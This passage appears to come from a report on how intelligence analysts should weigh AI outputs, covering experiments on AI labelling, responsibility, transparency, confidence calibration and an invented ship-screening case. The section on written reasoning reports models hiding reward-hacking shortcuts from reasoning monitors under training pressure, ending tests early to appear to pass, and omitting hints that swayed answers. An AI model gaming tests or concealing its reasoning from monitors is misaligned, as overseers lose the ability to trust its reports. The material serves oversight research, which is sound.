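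Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents. The researchers told a random third of the managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another third that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same whatever the label.

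Across all 813 managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Differences between the "AI tool" and "AI employee" labels appeared among managers whose own firms already had AI agents on the chart:

| Outcome | "AI tool" label, firms with AI on the chart | Change under "AI employee" label, same firms | Change under "AI employee" label, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
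| Review accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Flags that marked real errors | 70% | −7.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Asked for a further review when asking had a price | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility the manager took personally | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

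F1 combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer catches (recall) with the share of her flags that mark real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who reviews text containing ten errors and flags six passages, four of them correctly, has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.5. Wiles and colleagues report a 16 per cent fall in F1, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of errors caught fell slightly more, by roughly a fifth, from 37 to about 30 per cent.

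The 44 per cent rise in requests for further review also needs careful interpretation, because managers had reward tickets at stake when they asked. Nearly everyone asked for a second review when there was no penalty for doing so, so the researchers gave three tickets to managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors and took three from those who asked after catching more. Under this rule, requests in firms with AI on the organisation chart rose from 50 per cent when the AI was labelled a tool to about 72 per cent when it was labelled an employee.

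Wiles sees these requests for a second review as managers passing the job on, or "kicking it down the road", as she put it in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But most managers caught well under half of the errors, so asking was often the right choice. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers asked when they needed to and refrained when they didn't. In the firms with AI on the organisation chart, the employee label raised that measure by about 17 points. This may only mean that managers asked more often in a setting where asking was usually right. The extra requests could still protect the final product, provided the second reviewer doesn't assume that the first has already checked carefully.

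If the subgroup made up 23 per cent of the final sample, its result rests on only about 60 managers under each label. The shifts in responsibility are statistically significant only at a lenient threshold, though the results for accuracy and requests are stronger. Bedard (2026) registered the three labels and the main outcomes in advance in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, but the public part of the registration does not mention the split by organisation chart. Firms were also not randomly assigned to put AI on the chart, and those that did tended to be larger and have more junior managers. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern by firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and did not find it.

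Besides the word "employee", the labels differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Six months without trouble is a fair reason to check less, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had been there just as long and managers did not review his drafts significantly worse.

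Press accounts have often left out that the finding applied to only one group of firms. Fortune (2026) reported that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published by BCG, which employs several of the researchers, states that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors but does not mention that this applied to only one group. HCAMag, which covers a later version of the paper from July 2026, reports the 16 per cent figure and says which group of firms it applies to.

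In an intelligence office, a nickname for the software probably does little harm if everyone regards it as a joke. The risk grows when the organisation itself treats the AI as a member of staff, and a plan to build "coworkers" into every analyst's platform could lead an agency to do this. However, Wiles and colleagues tested private-sector managers under time pressure, and nobody has repeated the experiment with analysts.

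### Whether people really pass the blame to the machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 people in total, that point the opposite way on responsibility. Participants imagined a two-member bank team that had handled loans badly, for instance by discriminating against applicants, with nothing to show which member was at fault. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

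People assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the human's partner was an AI rather than another person. In the first study, participants who imagined themselves on the team assigned themselves 47.8 points when working with an AI and 40.8 when working with a person. The effect appeared for both serious and minor harm, and whether people judged themselves or someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to perceived autonomy, because people see the AI as constrained by its instructions and the human as able to have acted differently.

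This conflicts with the organisation-chart experiment less than it first seems to, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two labels for an AI. The Wiles paper also allows a comparison of the AI employee with the human one. In firms without AI on the chart, managers took about 4 points more responsibility for the AI employee's drafts than for the human's, as Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, though the difference could be chance. In firms with AI on the chart, they took about 6 points less. Perhaps people accept the blame while the AI looks like a constrained helper, and begin to share it once the organisation has given the AI a recognised position. If so, the tendency to take more responsibility for an AI's work than for a human's may weaken as models become more autonomous. The loan studies used imagined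 cases and were not preregistered, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings.

People can feel responsible for a task and still check it poorly. The British Psychological Society summarises an older experiment in which people searched images for defects, either alone or in a team with a robot. Those working alone found about four in five defects, while those paired with the robot found about three in five. Both groups spent a similar time on the task, and both strongly agreed that they had worked hard and felt responsible for it. So when an analyst sincerely says she still checks everything, that is weak evidence that she does.

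*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) covers two experiments on this kind of slackening, each with 400 people. In one, participants screened venture-capital proposals with an AI that the researcher presented as either an analytical tool or a teammate. The other used content moderation and also varied how accountable participants were for their decisions, to test whether accountability would undo the effect. According to the title, a humanlike label makes people slacken. But the work is public as a data deposit from May 2026 rather than as a journal article, and the deposit's description gives the design without the results, so it doesn't yet support either side.

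### What the colleague view gets right

People who work with a model often do better than people who work without one. In a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it (Dell'Acqua and others, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2025). In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The teams of one person and one agent made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while the all-human teams made better images. These results are good reasons to use a model, but not to call it a colleague, because neither experiment compared the same AI presented as an instrument and as a colleague.

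A more serious objection is that a language model can affect which questions an analyst asks, whereas a gauge only measures what its user has already decided to measure. If she asks a model for five explanations of a general's dismissal, she may give a sixth less consideration because the first five are already neatly written out. If everyone in the office uses the same model, they may all start from the same five. A critic quoted in Washington Technology fears that models' orderly reasoning discourages experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions.

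An accuracy score for single answers would not measure this influence. The comparison with a gauge is therefore incomplete, and an office has to look at what the model leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. But the objection is not a reason to treat the model as a colleague, because a confident colleague who speaks first in a meeting narrows the discussion in much the same way.

The comparison is weakest for questions whose answers may never become known, such as why a general lost his post, because the model has no track record on them. An analyst can still use the model's reasons. If one reason is that the dismissal came two days after a failed missile test, she can look up both dates, and the reason is equally good whether it comes from a model or from the most senior person in the building. But she has no similar basis for giving a conclusion extra weight because the model reached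 it.

For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. They concluded that a model can shift between the roles of tool and teammate, and can be both at once. Interviewees were comfortable with a model that made suggestions while they decided. They grew hesitant when it contributed to the judgement itself, because it was no longer obvious who owned the outcome. Yet many valued it as a partner for brainstorming, where everything was provisional. Teams moved a model from one role to the other by narrowing its task or adding a review. One engineer attributed their team's breakthrough to making the model's role clearer rather than improving the model.

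These people were describing their own habits, in a business where testing usually catches bad ideas. An intelligence analyst may use one chat window to explore explanations and, an hour later, to draft the assessment, and a guess from the first conversation can turn up in the draft as if it were established. So analysts may not have to choose whether the model as a whole is a tool or a teammate, but they still have to know which kind of output they are looking at.

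David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, claims that training models to present themselves as mere tools teaches them dishonesty. If a model does form something like a view, and training rewards it for denying this, it learns to give a false account of itself. It might then also give false accounts of things that matter more to an analyst, such as why it left a report out of a summary. Researchers would need to test how far such habits spread. But the instrument view that analysts need is a rule about how much weight people give to an output, so it does not require the model to deny having views. A model can state that it leans towards one explanation, and the analyst can still use the model's record to decide how much weight to give that leaning.

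### Models that plan and act

An agent is even less like a gauge, because it plans a series of steps and carries them out, making choices as it goes. Wiles and colleagues describe a hypothetical finance agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, chases missing documents and schedules routine payments, but cannot release money until a manager approves. An agent used in intelligence analysis might similarly choose which archives to search, request imagery and draft a note.

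An office can still measure how often such an agent succeeds over repeated runs, but that figure helps an analyst less with a single case than a classifier's error rate does. One run may search the right archive and the next the wrong one, and every later step depends on that choice. Agents can also do damage before anyone reads their output. An analyst can ignore a wrong label on a photograph, but an agent that queries a foreign partner service has already revealed what the agency is interested in.

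Studies use the label "teammate" for different kinds of AI system. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 53 experiments on human–AI teams and note that in nearly half of the literature the "teammate" was an assistant that acted only when the user told it to. They studied an agent that was closer to the commercial products. Google placed it in more than 20 of its own teams over five months. It had its own account and a friendly manner, joined group chats, and could file bug reports or schedule meetings without being asked.

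Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The agent often missed the teams' unwritten rules, which disrupted their work. Users were also unsure what it was or how to treat it, and many felt it should earn its freedom to act gradually. Qadri and colleagues, who include some of the agent's developers, conclude that such systems are a new kind of organisational actor, neither tool nor human teammate. This is consistent with the organisation-chart experiment, in which managers treated ALEX-3 differently from both the tool and the human.

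AI agents may belong in a new category, but an office can decide how to manage them without a theory of that category. Letting an agent earn more freedom applies much the same idea as the instrument view to permissions. An agent that has searched one archive reliably for three months can search it without approval, but that record doesn't justify letting it contact a partner service. It makes sense to borrow limits on authority and a responsible supervisor from staff management, and neither requires giving the agent a job title.

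### How the model should present its output

Analysts can weigh an output by its record and its evidence only if the model writes in a way that lets them, and the most useful practice is to separate evidence from inference. An analyst who reads only that "the general is under house arrest" cannot assess the claim. If the draft instead states that two reports place his car at his home all week, that no report mentions guards, and that house arrest is the model's inference from his absence at a parade, she can check the reports, and she may know that he has been ill, which could explain his absence.

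The largest developers have published rules against flattery. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* require that the factual part of an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases it. The model may acknowledge the user's position, but it should not change its stance solely to agree. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise rules out sycophancy and calls for honesty even when it is unwelcome.

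Such rules describe what the companies aim for, so an office should test how the model actually behaves. It can ask the model each test question twice, saying once that the analyst expects an attack and once that she expects an exercise. If the model's conclusion changes to match the analyst's stated expectation in 12 of 50 pairs, its agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. In the meantime, analysts can guard against this by leaving their own views out of their questions.

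Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), found an advantage in having a model express doubt in the first person, although the instrument view seems to favour impersonal wording. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an invented AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a similar but weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

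Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people generally overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length added no accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. Neither study involved analysts, but together they suggest that banning "I" from a model's vocabulary would achieve little. An office should care more about whether the model expresses doubt in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

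It is less obvious when a model should offer a view at all. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge or civil servant. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on heated political questions, and if asked, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the conclusion plainly, even if it is unwelcome. This partly addresses Dalrymple's concern, because the model can withhold an opinion without pretending to have none.

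A model should keep its policy preferences out of assessments, as an analyst should. If a military build-up is under way, for example, ministers decide whether the government should respond with sanctions. But the analyst has to judge whether the build-up will lead to an attack, so withholding the model's estimate would waste information. When she asks for a probability, the model should give one, with the evidence for and against. It should usually wait until she asks, because an estimate at the top of the page will affect how she reads everything below it.

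## Showing how an output was produced

When a model gives evidence for an estimate, the analyst still has to check that the evidence exists and supports the conclusion. Developers offer "transparency" to help with this, but they use the word for four different things: provenance, confidence, explanations and documentation. An analyst who gets one of these can easily assume that it serves the same purpose as the others.

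### Four things called transparency

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from. If an analyst reads in a draft that a general missed a parade, she can use the record to open the source report, check its date and notice that a second report came from the same informant. Provenance cannot show whether the model interpreted the report correctly, or whether the search missed a better one. The record's reliability also depends on what produced it. If the surrounding software logs every document it passes to a language model, the log does not depend on the model. A citation the model writes is generated text, and it may point to a real report that does not support the sentence.

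A confidence score helps an analyst decide which outputs to check first, if someone has tested the scores against known answers. It does not show why a case is doubtful. A score of 60 per cent on a photograph may reflect haze, an odd camera angle or a type of launcher rare in the training data, and the analyst would respond differently to each.

An explanation describes why an input led to a particular output. For an image classifier, it may be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the result. For a fraud flag, it may be a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the result, such as "no flag if the account were more than a month old". A language model's explanation is usually written in prose. An explanation can show that a model labelled a truck as a launcher because of a shadow, but it can't prove that an output is right, since a model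 may pick out the correct part of the picture and still mislabel it.

Documentation covers the system as a whole, including what data the developers trained it on, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI) (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common formats, model cards and datasheets. Documentation helps an analyst judge whether the model suits the task. A warning that the model tends to make errors in haze is useful when she can see haze in a photograph, but it does not help her find the errors among clear photographs.

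An analyst might receive an intercepted message with a complete record of its source and a translation marked 95 per cent confident. She would still need the translation model's documentation to learn that the speaker's dialect was missing from the training data.

### What Directive 203 requires of analysts

Intelligence services had rules for showing the basis of a judgement long before they had language models. The US rules go back to a 2004 law, which drew on the findings of the commission on the September 11 attacks (Belfer Center, 2024). The law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes. ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the first version to 2007 and the most recent approval to June 2023.

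ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, informed by all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of tradecraft. Four of those rules are directly relevant to what a model should show.

The rule on sourcing requires analysts to identify their sources and describe what affects the quality of each, including its age, its access to the information, its possible bias and the chance that an adversary planted it. A list of links meets only part of this rule because it doesn't describe the quality of the sources. For example, a language model can cite six reports without mentioning that one comes from a man who left the ministry two years ago and may no longer have access to current information.

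The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. It gives the likelihood terms fixed ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Confidence depends on factors such as the amount and quality of the source material. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

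A model's score usually conflates how likely an event is with how good the evidence is. A 70 per cent chance of an attack might summarise thirty good reports that mostly point one way, or it might be a guess from a single report. One more report would hardly change the first estimate but could halve the second. Offices could avoid this by having the model's output show likelihood and evidence quality in separate fields.

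Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. They must state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Suppose a draft reads, "The fleet returned to port because fuel was short." An intercept mentions the fuel shortage and a satellite image shows the ships in port, but no source shows that the shortage caused the return.

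The rule on alternatives requires plausible competing explanations and indicators that would make each more or less likely. A language model can list five explanations in seconds, but the list doesn't meet the rule until somebody has assessed them. Asking which observation would count against each explanation is more useful than just listing them.

Another of the nine rules, which is easy to overlook, requires analysts to state whether a judgement differs from what the office published before. A model without access to the earlier assessments cannot do this, and it may reverse the office's position without any sign of the change.

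Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, questioned whether reviewers' ratings of products under the directive are reliable or valid. Agencies have since added rules on citation, including a December 2024 standard that covers open-source data and AI-backed services, according to ExecutiveGov.

### A scorecard for AI systems

In 2019 a team supported by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security adapted the nine tradecraft rules to AI, producing the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* presents it as a standard checklist for people who build and use AI systems. A rater scores the system from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of the nine criteria, for a total between 9 and 36. The directive requires a report to describe its sources, and the corresponding MAST criterion rates how well the system can identify the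 sources behind its results.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scorecard can be used to distinguish better systems from worse ones. They built two versions of each of two systems, one meant to score high and one meant to score low, and gave them to professionals who do the kind of work the systems support.

Salehi and colleagues randomly assigned 146 airport security officers to one of two versions of a system that compared the photograph on an identity document with a photograph from an airport checkpoint. The high-scoring version added a confidence score, highlighted facial features, warnings about expired or altered documents, and details of the training photographs.

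The other system grouped and summarised news stories from a fictional city. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to find a terrorist threat in the stories, some of which were red herrings, and write a 250-word report on it. The high-scoring version also provided the original documents, figures for how closely topics were related, and a datasheet on the underlying models.

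| Measure | Face matching, low version | Face matching, high version | News summaries, low version | News summaries, high version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 21.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Rating for accuracy (1–4) | 2.42 | 2.82 | 1.92 | 3.18 |
| Trust (general questionnaire) | 4.18 | 4.62 | 4.42 | 5.11 |
| Performance | 75% correct | 77% correct | 3.33 out of 5 | 2.82 out of 5 |

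The high versions earned significantly higher totals in both experiments. Trust rose significantly for face matching but not for the summaries, and a second trust questionnaire showed no significant overall difference for either system. Neither the analysts nor the airport officers performed significantly better with the high version. The analysts who had it wrote slightly worse reports on average, but the two groups had only 11 and 12 people, so the difference could easily be chance. The officers took about two seconds longer over each pair of photographs when they used the high version.

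The accuracy ratings are the most worrying result. Both face-matching versions used the same algorithm, which was right only about 56 per cent of the time on a set of difficult photographs. Officers whose version showed additional information still rated it as more accurate than the other officers rated theirs.

Some of the additions were also easy to misread. In pilot tests, non-experts thought that the size of a bubble on a chart showed how important a topic was, when it showed only how frequent the topic was. Salehi and colleagues explained the chart to the analysts in a training video but did not check whether they had understood it.

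MAST ratings and trust ratings rose and fell together in both experiments. This is weak support for the scorecard, because the same people answered both sets of questions just after using the system, and a good general impression would raise both ratings. Salehi and colleagues describe the link between MAST and appropriate trust as an open question. An office can still use the nine criteria as a list of things to ask a vendor for, but a total of 28 does not show that the outputs are right.

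### Whether people rely better when they see more

Early research cast doubt on the idea that explanations would cure over-reliance. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues studied whether a person and a model would do better together than either did alone when the model explained its recommendations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later researchers called this problem the white-box paradox, in which people can come to see wrong advice as reliable because it was explained.

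A confidence score seems less likely to mislead, since it can warn people off as well as reassure them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from what looked like an AI system, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles.

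On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, showing high confidence in correct advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On seven the label was misleading, and on the remaining five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. When wrong advice carried high confidence, people were more likely to abandon a correct answer. When correct advice carried low confidence, most people who started with a wrong answer kept it.

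Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of well-calibrated and badly calibrated confidence, but every participant saw both kinds of label in one sequence. Of the 15 high and low labels, eight pointed the right way, barely better than chance. The experiment shows how strongly people follow a label and that they benefit when it is right, but not how much an office would gain by replacing a badly calibrated model with a well-calibrated one. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the outputs it marks 90 per cent, and its score will mislead people on those. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, so some of the difference in results may come from the puzzles' difficulty.

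Participants rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a larger gap than between advice with well-matched labels (2.21) and advice with badly matched labels (2.09). An office that chose between models by asking analysts which one they found useful might therefore pick the one with the most confident-sounding advice.

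Few experiments of this kind involve working analysts. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with an AI recommendation for every alert. Four styles of explanation took turns, four alerts apiece:

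| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The written rationale was the quickest to use, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most effort. One counterfactual was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Participants could sometimes move a slider to see the recommendation change. Combining a confidence display with an optional rationale worked best, though not significantly better than counterfactuals.

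Every participant had an explanation when sorting alerts, so the experiment can rank the four styles but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation. The last column, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", contains scores on a trust questionnaire, where a higher number means only more trust. She also describes the changes of mind under the combined style as justified, although the software counted every change, good or bad. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. She considers the design advice she draws from the results preliminary.

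Ventura and colleagues tested documentation rather than explanations of single outputs. They showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, some participants saw no examples of the system's predictions, and others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones or both. A final group saw both and learned that a small rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the result. The researchers compared people's trust in each prediction with how well the system had done on the cases they saw.

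Telling people about the weakness made a difference only when compared with giving no examples, and then only in ratings of single cases and on some of the benchmarks. The set of 15 pictures a person saw mattered far more, accounting for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched performance, while the introductory information added about 3 per cent. Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The participants were lay people, and the study measured their trust but not whether they would have acted on the advice. Still, a general warning about blurring gives lay people little help in deciding which pictures to doubt.

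### Whether the explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation helps people decide well only when it lets them verify the output, and few explanations do. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so they over-rely less when an explanation makes checking easy compared with doing the task themselves. For example, a person can trace a route drawn through a maze in a few seconds and see whether it reaches the exit or runs into a wall, while finding a route from scratch may take minutes. A list of the features that most influenced a prediction doesn't give people a comparable way to check whether the prediction is right.

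The MAST experiments fit this argument. An airport officer can compare two faces in about the time it takes to read a confidence score, so the additional panels could not save any work. In the news task, analysts could not use a datasheet and similarity figures to confirm that a plot existed. They could confirm it with the original documents, but still had to work out which ones mattered, which was most of the task.

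In the security experiment, counterfactuals took longer than written rationales and demanded more effort, but led to more correct decisions. The easiest explanation to read is therefore not always the best. This result does not refute Fok and Weld, who compare checking an output with redoing the task, because nobody in the security experiment sorted alerts unaided.

The logic puzzles are harder to reconcile with the argument if it is meant to cover every kind of transparency. A confidence label doesn't help people check a puzzle, but their accuracy rose considerably when the labels were accurate. Information can improve decisions by directing attention to doubtful outputs, even if it makes none of them easier to verify. The claim is more plausible if limited to explanations of single outputs, but the later studies test even this narrower claim only indirectly, since none of them deliberately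 varied how much effort checking took.

Suppose an analyst is checking a claim in a draft that relies on a 200-page inspection report. If the draft cites only the whole report, she has an afternoon's reading to do, but if it gives the page number and the relevant sentence, she can check the claim in a minute. She should also read the surrounding paragraph, because a quotation can be accurate and still misrepresent its source. There is no similarly quick way to check for omissions. If the draft ignores a report that contradicts it, she will find out only by searching for herself.

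### Why written reasoning is not a record

Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, but these steps are not necessarily an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion. A model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and training favours reasoning that leads to well-graded answers. This does not guarantee that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer, or that every step had an influence. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer.

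One way to test faithfulness is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to its questions. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about one time in four. That model is now old, and the rate for current models may be quite different. But if the rate is still well below 100 per cent, an analyst faces the same problem, because a sycophantic model may be swayed by her wording and give reasons that never mention it.

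Researchers can also alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of fault into the reasoning of 13 models on mathematical problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 per cent, so the written steps affected their answers. Larger models held up much better against such errors, and superfluous steps did little harm even to the smallest. Although the study was about robustness, it matters to anyone who reads the reasoning as a record of how an answer was produced, because a model that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step did not rely on that step as written.

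Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative while appearing to improve it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's reasoning. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good grade without doing the task properly. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

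Anyone monitoring that run by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison shows that a model's reasoning can look better without its behavior improving, though it doesn't estimate how often a model in ordinary use leaves something out.

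The reasoning is still worth reading. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor looked for cases where a model ended its tests early to appear to pass. The monitor caught 60 per cent of cases from the model's actions alone and 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning. An analyst should follow up any mention of a doubtful source or a guess in the reasoning, but she should not be reassured if there is none.

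The office can test more directly whether a particular report shaped a conclusion. If a model's reasoning presents one intercept as decisive, the office can ask the question ten times with the intercept in the folder and ten times without it. It needs several runs of each because answers vary even when the documents are the same. If the conclusion is the same in all twenty runs, either the intercept was not decisive or another document supplied the same information. This takes too long for routine work, but it is feasible for the few judgements on which a minister may act.

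### One flagged ship, from bare verdict to full display

The following case is invented. A model that screens ships in a strait produces this output:

> *Calla Bay*: flagged. Suspected illicit cargo.

The analyst can accept the flag, ignore it or begin an investigation from nothing. If she knows the model's record she may know that most of its flags are false, but she has no means of telling whether this is one of them. Suppose the system also lists its sources:

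> The sources are (A) the owner's cargo declaration, 2 March; (B) the departure record from the loading port, 4 March; (C) ship-tracking signals, 4–9 March; (D) a shipping news site, 8 March; and (E) a partner service's report, 9 March, which cites D.

She can now see that the partner service's report repeats the news site, so the two count as one source. She can also see that the declaration comes from the owner, who has a motive to lie, and that the port record belongs to the present voyage. The list doesn't reveal what any of the documents contains, so the system adds the passages it used:

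Item A reads "6,000 tonnes of wheat," and item B reads "Draught on departure: 8.4 metres." Item C records no signal from 02:00 to 13:00 on 6 March. Item D reads "The ship may have switched off its transponder," and item E reads "The ship switched off its transponder."

The passages expose a change in certainty, because "may have" on the news site became a plain statement in the partner's report. They would also let her catch a mistranslation, or a draught in feet that the model had read as metres. But she still has to guess how the passages add up to an accusation. The inference steps set that out:

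> 1. With 6,000 tonnes of wheat, the ship should have a draught of about 7.1 metres. 2. Its draught was 8.4 metres, so it carried roughly 2,500 tonnes more than declared. 3. The ship switched off its transponder for 11 hours. 4. During those hours it took on the undeclared cargo from another vessel. This reasoning assumes that the ship's ballast tanks were empty.

The fourth step is impossible because a transfer at sea on 6 March, when the signal disappeared, cannot explain a draught the port measured on 4 March. The third step relies on the partner's firmer wording. The first two steps could still be right, but they depend on the assumption, since 2,500 tonnes of ballast water would explain the difference equally well. The steps may not be what actually produced the flag, but she can see that the argument fails without knowing whether they were.

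Next comes confidence, with likelihood and the quality of the evidence in separate fields:

The model score is 0.91. Office records show that 14 of 60 past flags with scores above 0.9 were correct. Illicit cargo is unlikely (20–45 per cent). Confidence in the basis for this judgement is low because there is only one measurement and the signal has an unexplained gap.

Without the office's record she might have read 0.91 as a 91 per cent chance. The record puts it nearer one in four, which still justifies more work on the *Calla Bay*. But the record describes past flags in general, and since she has just found a hole in the argument for this one, her own estimate should probably be lower. The last addition is a statement of known gaps:

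> The ballast records and the satellite images for 6 March were not checked, nor was whether other ships lost their signal at the same time. The developers tested the model mainly on container ships, and the *Calla Bay* is a general cargo ship.

From this, she knows what to look for next. She checks the tracking data and finds that nine other ships in the area disappeared at 02:00 and came back at 13:00, which suggests a faulty receiver. Only the draught remains unexplained, so she asks the port for the ballast record before anyone considers boarding the ship. The note about container ships gives her another reason to doubt the model's estimate of the normal draught.

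A list of known gaps includes only those somebody has noticed. If the *Calla Bay* changed owners in February and the system never searched the ownership registers, nothing in the display would indicate the sale, and the analyst would have to think of looking for it herself.

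## Weighing and checking an output in a single case

Even with sources, inferences and gaps on display, an analyst has to decide how far an output should move her own judgement and whether to check it first. A short routine helps with both decisions. She records what she thinks, looks at the output, finds out what it rests on, decides whether to check it, and then revises her judgement and notes why. These are rough times for an invented flag on a ship:

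| Step | What the analyst does | Time | What goes wrong if she skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Writes down a probability and her reasons, or "don't know" | 2 minutes | She can't tell later whether the model changed her mind |
| Look | Reads the output and the model's record on similar cases | 2 minutes | She may take a score of 0.91 for a 91 per cent chance |
| Trace | Compares the model's sources with those she has already used | 5–15 minutes | She may count the same evidence twice |
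| Decide | Compares the cost of a check with the harm it could prevent | 1 minute | She checks what is easy to check |
| Revise | Writes down the new probability and what changed it | 3 minutes | Nobody can learn from the case |

Weighing an output this way takes about 15 to 25 minutes, not counting the check itself. That is reasonable for an output that feeds a judgement somebody will act on, but impossible for an analyst who gets four hundred alerts an hour. For an alert queue, the office can go through the same reasoning once for each type of alert and set a rule for that type.

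### Judging before looking

An analyst has to record her first judgment before she sees the output, because after reading "probable smuggler" she can no longer be sure what she would have thought without it.

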